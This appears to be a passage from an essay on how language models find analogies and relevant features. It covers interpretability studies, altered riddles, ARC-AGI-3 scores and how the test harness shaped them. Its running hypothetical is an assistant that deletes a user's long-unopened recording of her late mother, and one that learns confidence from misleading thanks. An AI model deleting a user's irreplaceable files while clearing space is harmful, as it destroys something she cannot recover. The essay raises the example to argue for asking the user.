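Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked inside three openly available models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, to see where analogies fail. A typical item was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept an item only if the model could name who wrote both books when asked directly, and dropped it if the model could still give the answer with Jane Austen's name left out. This made it unlikely that a wrong answer came from missing knowledge or a right one from lucky association.

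In the items that a model got wrong, its internal representations usually still contained facts about Austen and *1984*. What they more often lacked was the relation, "author of". The researchers then tried two repairs. First they replaced the opening pair with one from an item that the model had solved, such as another book and its author. This corrected up to 38.4% of the errors. For the errors that remained, they copied the model's representation of "Jane Austen" into the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the sentence. This corrected up to 38.1% of those. For Gemma, which had the highest figure for both, the total was

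1 − (1 − 0.384) × (1 − 0.381) ≈ 0.619,

or about 62% of the errors.

In the cases fixed by the second repair, the model had apparently extracted something useful from the first pair but failed to pass it on. People tend to have more trouble finding the relation, and can apply it fairly easily once they have it. The 38.1% is probably somewhat high, because Lee and colleagues reported the best result among many combinations of layers, and the repairs covered only three relations.

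They also gave models a choice between two stories, one analogous to a source story and one that only shared many of its nouns. When a model chose correctly, words in the source story tended to pair with words in the analogous story, meaning that each was the other's closest match inside the network. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the pairing was often stronger with the other story. This looks much like the one-to-one matching in Gentner's structure-mapping theory, although the researchers measured a correlation and did not show that the pairing caused the choice.

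### Stories that share a proverb

Newer models are much better at this kind of matching. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs such as "slow and steady wins the race". A model read one story and scored 20 others by how closely they paralleled it. Stories illustrating the same proverb counted as matches, whatever they were about. Some of the non-matching stories resembled the first one on the surface.

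GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored a matching story higher than a non-matching one about 89% of the time. Two small Llama 3 models did so 45% and 49% of the time, no better than chance. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the best current models are more likely to score above 89% than below it.

The researchers also tested whether the small models contained information that they failed to use. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify matching stories from a model's internal activity. The probe and the prompted models both scored about 0.35 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1. The small models apparently had no unused ability to match stories, or at least none that a simple probe could find.

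A second task seemed to give the opposite result. The models had to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that formed a rhetorical pattern with a given phrase. A probe on the smallest Llama model scored 0.93, but the model itself scored only 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues take this to show that a model can encode rhetorical structure without being able to use it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe may have detected that two phrases were neighbours. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The prompted model couldn't use distance because the prompts listed the candidates in random order.

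### The order of the lessons

A model can also carry a lesson over from facts that it learned in training, with no source in the prompt. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied when this works. In one of their examples, a model learns three things:

1. A chair is used for resting.
2. A sofa is used for resting.
3. A sofa is furniture.

Suppose a network is taught that chairs and sofas are both for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. The test is whether it will classify a chair as furniture, which it was never taught. Researchers proved that a simplified network will do so if it learns all three facts together, or learns the two about resting first. Learning the shared use gives "chair" and "sofa" nearly the same internal representation, so whatever the network later learns about one also applies to the other. But if it learns that a sofa is furniture before it learns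 that a sofa is for resting, it associates "furniture" with the sofa alone. It can then reproduce all three facts perfectly and still do no better than chance at classifying the chair.

The proof makes failure easier by freezing part of the network between the two stages, but the same pattern appeared without freezing. GPT-2, an old and small model, transferred the category every time when it learned the similarity early and 0.7% of the time when it learned it late. In Qwen-3-8B, a larger model, the effect was weaker but still clear:

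| Order of training | Chair-type questions answered as predicted |
|---|---|
| All facts together | 84% |
| Category last | 75% |
| Similarity last | 34% |

The last row is worrying for new situations because people often learn only later that two things are alike, as when somebody realises that an old voicemail is a keepsake. A model can still make the connection without further training if a prompt points it out, but this research doesn't cover that case. It suggests that teaching a model the missing similarity in later training may not be enough for the model to draw all the conclusions that should follow.

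Xu and colleagues counted a transfer as a success whether or not its conclusion was true. People rest on beaches as well as on furniture, so the same mechanism could lead a model to classify a beach as furniture. A model that relies on this kind of resemblance can transfer a property even when the shared feature is irrelevant to it.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

A reasoner can therefore fail in the opposite way, by following a precedent that does not apply. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Soffer and colleagues (2025) changed the riddle to make it clear that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

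They made similar changes to problems in medical ethics. In a standard case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive, and the question is whether doctors may overrule them. In the altered version, the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but many of the models still recommended overruling them. This is more serious than a mistake on a riddle, because the models had the right principle for the standard case and applied it to a case with no refusal to overrule.

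Holyoak and Koh's account of memory fits these errors well. Each detail that matches the famous case adds to the cues for recalling it. Nearly every detail of the altered case matches, so a single changed fact has little effect on the total. But that fact can make the famous solution fail. If the doctor in the radiation problem had only one source of rays, for example, the general's plan would no longer help in the same way.

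People also follow bad precedents. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they tried the radiation problem. Some suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Of these 24 students, ten went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of the other 21. By the terms of the puzzle that can't work, since it affects the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. (The students had orders to write down every idea, even ones they later rejected, so some may have seen the flaw.)

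Early in 2026, many language models answered a simpler question wrongly. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. The models recommended walking, citing exercise and fuel. Precedents for short trips do favour walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. The question leaves out this decisive fact because any driver would take it for granted, whereas the altered riddles change a fact in a famous puzzle. The solver has to see that the purpose of the trip makes distance nearly irrelevant.

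A correct answer to the car wash question from a model of late 2026 proves little, because the question and its answer have been widely shared online for months. A fresh question of the same kind would be more informative, such as whether to phone the optician or go in person to get bent glasses straightened. The altered riddles have the same problem now that researchers have published them. Models that reason before answering can try to avoid such mistakes by checking the familiar answer against each fact in the question. That works better for the surgeon riddle, which states the surgeon's relationship to the boy, than for the car wash question, which doesn't state that the car has to be there.

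### Who chose the source

Gick and Holyoak told students in a hint that one of three stories might be useful. In Gowers's terms, picking one story out of three takes less than two bits. Picking one useful case out of a million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The students also learned from the hint that there was something to find. Gick and Holyoak suspected that students with the hint simply tried each story in turn, and pointed out that nobody could do this with everything they remember.

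Most of the tests on models give at least as much help. The experimenters wrote the source and the target, or chose them because they shared a relation or a proverb, and the model had to find the intended match. A story about a patient runner could also illustrate loyalty or the value of a good coach, but only the proverb its writer had started from counted as correct. The 89% score on the proverb stories is therefore good evidence that the best models can match two cases by their underlying structure, and that mapping is no longer their main obstacle. We can infer little from it about whether they would think of the right case unprompted, or notice that they had thought of the wrong one. The unit-distance problem is better evidence of unprompted recall than any of the analogy tests, because nobody had picked out number theory for the model in advance.

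A harder test would offer two source stories that teach opposite lessons. In one, an army splits up and wins, as the general's did, while in the other, a stronger enemy destroys the small groups one at a time. Both stories could apply to a small company deciding whether to open in ten cities at once. The right lesson for the company depends on whether a large rival could drive the new branches out of business one at a time. If the test mentioned this only in passing, or left the model to ask about it, a high score would show that the model could tell which precedent to trust.

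## Finding out what matters when nobody says

Gick and Holyoak's students did much better once they knew that one of three stories might help. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games for testing AI agents, comes with no such hint. ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by François Chollet, released it in March 2026. An agent isn't told what the objects in a game are, which of them matter or what counts as winning. It has to find a useful decomposition on its own, which a reasoner can do according to the third premise of the sufficiency claim.

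### A grid of coloured cells

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, and completing one level brings up the next. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the only instructions are a few sentences telling the agent that it is playing a game and should win, and how to submit a move.

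A grid of that size has 4,096 cells, so an agent that can click anywhere has nearly 17 million (4,096²) ways to make its first two clicks. It won't get far by trying every sequence of clicks. The designers wanted levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they accepted easier opening levels.

The designers also limited what a player needs to know. The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numerals or pictures of everyday things like keys, and green doesn't mean "go". Each game has several mechanics, and the later levels are hard because the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked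 whether a single program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, they considered the games too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. So ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that most people can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

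The score for a level depends on how many moves the agent takes:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the human number of moves, so the slowest possible success scores 4%. An agent that uses fewer moves than the human number can score slightly more than 100% on a level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, so an agent that matches people on the first four and fails the last gets 10/15, or about 67%.

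This score counts only moves, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. The frame problem is partly about how much thinking is needed, which the score doesn't measure. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run separately.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agent could get that by matching people on the opening level of about one game in 13 and failing everything else. (The launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) gave 0.26% for frontier AI. In April, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the foundation eased the scoring by comparing agents with the median tester instead of the second-best one.)

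By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its researchers found that the test's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise earlier messages, its score on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided developers hadn't made them for ARC-AGI-3 and anyone could use them.

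ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and one from a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100%.

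| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | 81.2% | |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people who compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% were using scores from two different tests. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

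Practice may explain some of the improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on thousands of similar games, and gives evidence that something like this happened with the foundation's earlier grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched number codes to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't explained the code. The designers therefore made the private games unlike the public ones. If Astra had practised on similar games, it would have had better precedents for how to explore, but would still have had to discover what mattered in each new game.

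Help from the harness raises a more direct doubt about whether the model was "unaided". Researchers at Duke University built a harness after working with a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. People had apparently built some of what mattered in the first game into the software, which didn't help in the second. This objection applies less to the provider adapter, because it preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for the games.

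### Guess, predict, act, revise

In its notes on one game, Astra recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the coordinates of the cells that controlled them. It then planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and shorten the first to 1. Nothing on the screen identified these patches of colour as mechanisms or controls, so Astra had to propose that description and test it.

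In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze-like game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added one for combat, one for patrolling guards, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A wrong prediction showed that its account of the game needed revising.

Older models also made guesses, but they were bad at choosing between them. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays from two models that had scored below 1%. The replays showed where a model had formed a hypothesis, dropped a correct one or kept a wrong one. In one common failure, which ARC Prize called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly identified what a move had just done but misunderstood how the game worked.

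Passing a check doesn't prove that an account is right, because many accounts can fit the same moves. One agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) writes its account of a game as a program and must show that the program exactly reproduces the past. A program could reproduce 30 moves by listing them, but it would be no help with the thirty-first. The agent therefore also simplifies its program at intervals, which favours general rules, much as Ord's preference for a simpler whole favoured the cone over the flat curve.

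Agents can also learn what to ignore by testing. ARC Prize describes one agent that stops clicking on types of object that never change anything. Dennett's robot R2D1 had to consider each irrelevant implication separately, whereas this agent can dismiss a whole type of object after a few clicks. To do so, it must first sort the objects into types, which is already a decomposition. The agent could go wrong when objects interact. A block that does nothing in the first ten moves might open a door once the player has moved something else, but the agent may have stopped clicking on blocks by then.

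### What the parts supplied and what acting supplied

Supporters of the sufficiency claim can count these results in their favour. The designers built the games from a few basic notions, much as Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis would suggest, and later levels from earlier ones. Astra's notes were about lengths, positions and turns, and its programs dealt with routes, fights and patrols. It could have learned all of these from text, and there is no sign that it needed a concept nobody had thought of before.

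Critics can reply that Astra could not have learned from any text which cell controlled which mechanism, or what arrangement would complete the level. It found that out by acting. Even people need to do this. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the fewest moves possible for someone who already understands a game with the fewest that any tester took on a first attempt. It attributes the difference to exploration, and the testers needed those extra moves even though they had all the core knowledge the games require.

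The two harnesses offer some further evidence. Astra had the same training in both, and so the same stock of familiar parts, but it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Much of the difference came from what it had worked out about the particular game. The gap doesn't cleanly measure what acting contributed, because the discarded reasoning included guesses and plans as well as observations. A cleaner test would be to ask an agent before its first move what the goal is and which objects matter, then ask again after 5, 10 and 20 moves. If familiar parts were enough by themselves, the later answers would be no better than the first.

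These results best support an intermediate view, in which a reasoner recombines familiar parts into several accounts of what might matter, then tests them by acting in ways that show which one is right. Past cases only have to supply a set of candidate accounts that includes a good one, not the correct weight of every part.

The two halves depend on each other. If an agent can think of 1,024 accounts of a game, and each move rules out half of those that remain, ten moves leave one account, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An agent whose knowledge lets it start with only 32 plausible accounts needs five moves. Better proposals may be one reason Astra needs about half as many moves as people, though it may also choose its moves better. But if the right account isn't among the 32, the agent will end up with a wrong account or none after five moves.

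The intermediate view weakens the third premise from the claim that a reasoner can find the right decomposition in any new situation to the claim that it can do so where it can test its guesses. Testing also helps with the second premise. A reasoner who doesn't know whether two parts interact can put them together and see what happens, though this is sometimes unsafe, as when mixing two chemicals could produce toxic gas.

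### When nothing answers back

The games are unusually good places to test guesses. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, so one trial can settle a question. An agent sees at once when it has completed a level, and its mistakes harm nobody. ARC Prize says the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. *ARC-AGI-3*, written before the high scores, argues that reasoning models can automate work only where they know the subject well and can get exact feedback on whether they are right.

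Feedback elsewhere is often noisy. To test whether a change in care raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, a hospital needs nearly 400 patients with the change and nearly 400 without it, by the usual statistical standards. Ten quick tests were enough to choose among 1,024 accounts of a game, but if recovery takes a year, ten tests in a hospital would be ten long trials. Researchers can run some of these trials at the same time, but only if they already know which questions to ask.

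Other tests could do too much harm. The assistant clearing out the laptop could find out how much the mother's recording matters by deleting it and watching what happens, but that would destroy the recording. It could make the test safer by moving the file to a holding folder for a month, which would work like the undo action in the games, but this helps only if the user notices in time that the file is missing. She hadn't opened it in eleven years and might not miss it until the anniversary of her mother's death, so a month without complaint would show very little.

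Asking her is much better. She can say at once whether she wants the recording, even if she had forgotten it was there. Asking works because she already has the answer and the assistant can reach her. It works less well for decisions that affect people who haven't been born, or that the user understands no better than the assistant does.

An agent can also test a guess by simulating it, as Astra did when it used its own model of a game to plan several moves ahead. Simulation is fast and does no harm, but the result depends on what the agent put into the model. The robot R1 could have simulated pulling the wagon out of the room a thousand times without predicting the explosion if its simulation didn't move the bomb along with the wagon.

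Supporters of the sufficiency claim can also reply that much of human writing records the results of tests. For example, we can learn what losing the last recording of his wife's voice does to a widower from the case of Stan Beaton, whose phone company erased his. On this view, a language model trained on text learns the results of many trials, most of them unplanned, and often doesn't need to run its own. This reply is strong where those results apply, but it doesn't help with combinations that nobody has tried. The written record may also be skewed, because people write about keepsakes they lost far more often than about old files they deleted and never thought of again.

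Testing also needs a standard of success. In ARC-AGI-3, a move matters if it helps to complete the level. An agent can learn by experimenting which actions lead to which results, but it can't learn from experiments alone which results to aim for. If the laptop's owner thanks the assistant for the extra space before she notices that the recording is gone, the assistant gets a signal of success for a serious mistake, and an agent that learned from such signals would become more confident each time.

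### Moral questions

Moral questions seldom come with a clear signal of success. On such questions, Kilov and colleagues' models lost their lead over lay people once irrelevant detail buried the relevant features. Astra's results suggest that newer models are much better at finding the important elements in a cluttered scene. But Astra could click on an object to see whether it did anything, while a model reading a story has no similar way to test whether a detail matters.

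A researcher can test whether irrelevant details affect a model's answers by adding some to a story and checking whether the model still names the same features. This measures whether the answers are stable, but not whether they are right. A model might name age as the main thing about the mother's recording, both before and after ten extra facts about the laptop are added. It would get a perfect score for stability, even though its wrong answer would lead it to delete the file.

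A better test would also change details that ought to matter. Half the pairs of stories would differ only in an irrelevant detail, and the other half in one that should change the judgment. A model that never changed its answer would get 50%, and so would one that always changed it. In the altered surgeon riddle, which belongs in the second half, the models that failed kept the old answer when they should have changed it.

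Someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that can depend on the question. The day of the week doesn't affect whether a passer-by should help an injured person, but it matters a lot to whether they should take the person to a clinic that closes at weekends. A test that always treated the day as irrelevant would penalise a model for taking it into account in the second case.

A 2026 proposal in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models recommends using unusual cases, such as a father who donates sperm to his son. People have written much less about this than about lying or stealing, so a model is less likely to have a ready-made verdict to repeat.

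The case is a good test of analogy because the most obvious precedents are misleading. It may bring incest to mind because it involves reproduction within a family, but a model that condemned it as incest would be relying on surface likeness. The father and his son's partner need have no sexual contact, and if they aren't related by blood, the usual worry about inbreeding doesn't arise either. Ordinary sperm donation is a closer match, but a model that treated the father as just another donor would miss the family relationships, which are much of what makes the case difficult. The child would be the genetic half-sibling of the man who brings it up. The son might find it hard to refuse his father's offer, or the father his son's request, and the family would have to decide what to tell the child.

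Graders could give credit for raising considerations like these even if they disagreed about the verdict. They would then be checking the model's answer against a list written by people, so the model might get no credit for an important consideration the list left out, just as someone who thinks of a new use for a screwdriver gets no credit on a test that counts only listed uses. One remedy is to show the model's additions to people who know such families well and ask whether they would have wanted to consider them. This would be a small test of relevance, although it would measure what those people find persuasive, and they could be wrong too.

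### Noticing that no precedent fits

An agent that can't test its guess can at least recognise that it is guessing. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, the psychologist Samuel Johnson and his colleagues argue that AI systems are especially weak at metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. For them, this includes the humility to recognise the limits of one's knowledge and the ability to adapt a strategy to its context. They expect better metacognition to make AI safer and help it cope with new environments.

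In ARC-AGI-3, an agent with a wrong account of the game soon makes a wrong prediction, so it often gets evidence of its limits. Without such evidence, it has to look for other signs. One is that two precedents fit about equally well but suggest opposite answers, as the two hypotheses about the coin did for Armstrong's agent. Another is that the familiar answer depends on an unchecked assumption. For example, the rule of deleting old, unopened files assumes that people don't want files they never open. An assistant that made this assumption explicit could ask whether it holds for a personal recording.

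An assistant that is cautious about everything is easy to build but wouldn't help much. Suppose the laptop holds 1,000 old files, five of which are keepsakes. An assistant that never asks will delete all five, while one that asks about every file leaves the user to do the whole job herself. One that asks about 20 files chosen at random will save only 0.1 keepsakes on average (20 × 5 ÷ 1,000). But if the assistant is much more likely to be unsure about keepsakes than about other files, the same 20 questions might cover four of the five. For that, it would have to be unsure about 80% of the keepsakes and only 1.6% of the other files (16 of 995).

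This kind of metacognition therefore requires much of the judgment it is supposed to check. To doubt the right files, the assistant must already have some sense of what makes a file a keepsake. Doubting is still easier than judging each file correctly, because the assistant only has to suspect that a recording might matter, and the user can decide whether it does.

The fifth keepsake is harder to save, because the assistant has no doubts about it and wouldn't ask even if it were made to ask whenever it was slightly unsure. It could instead ask about groups of files, such as all personal audio recordings, and let the user look through the list. She might then spot a file the assistant had misjudged, provided the assistant had grouped it with the recordings and not with the old installers.
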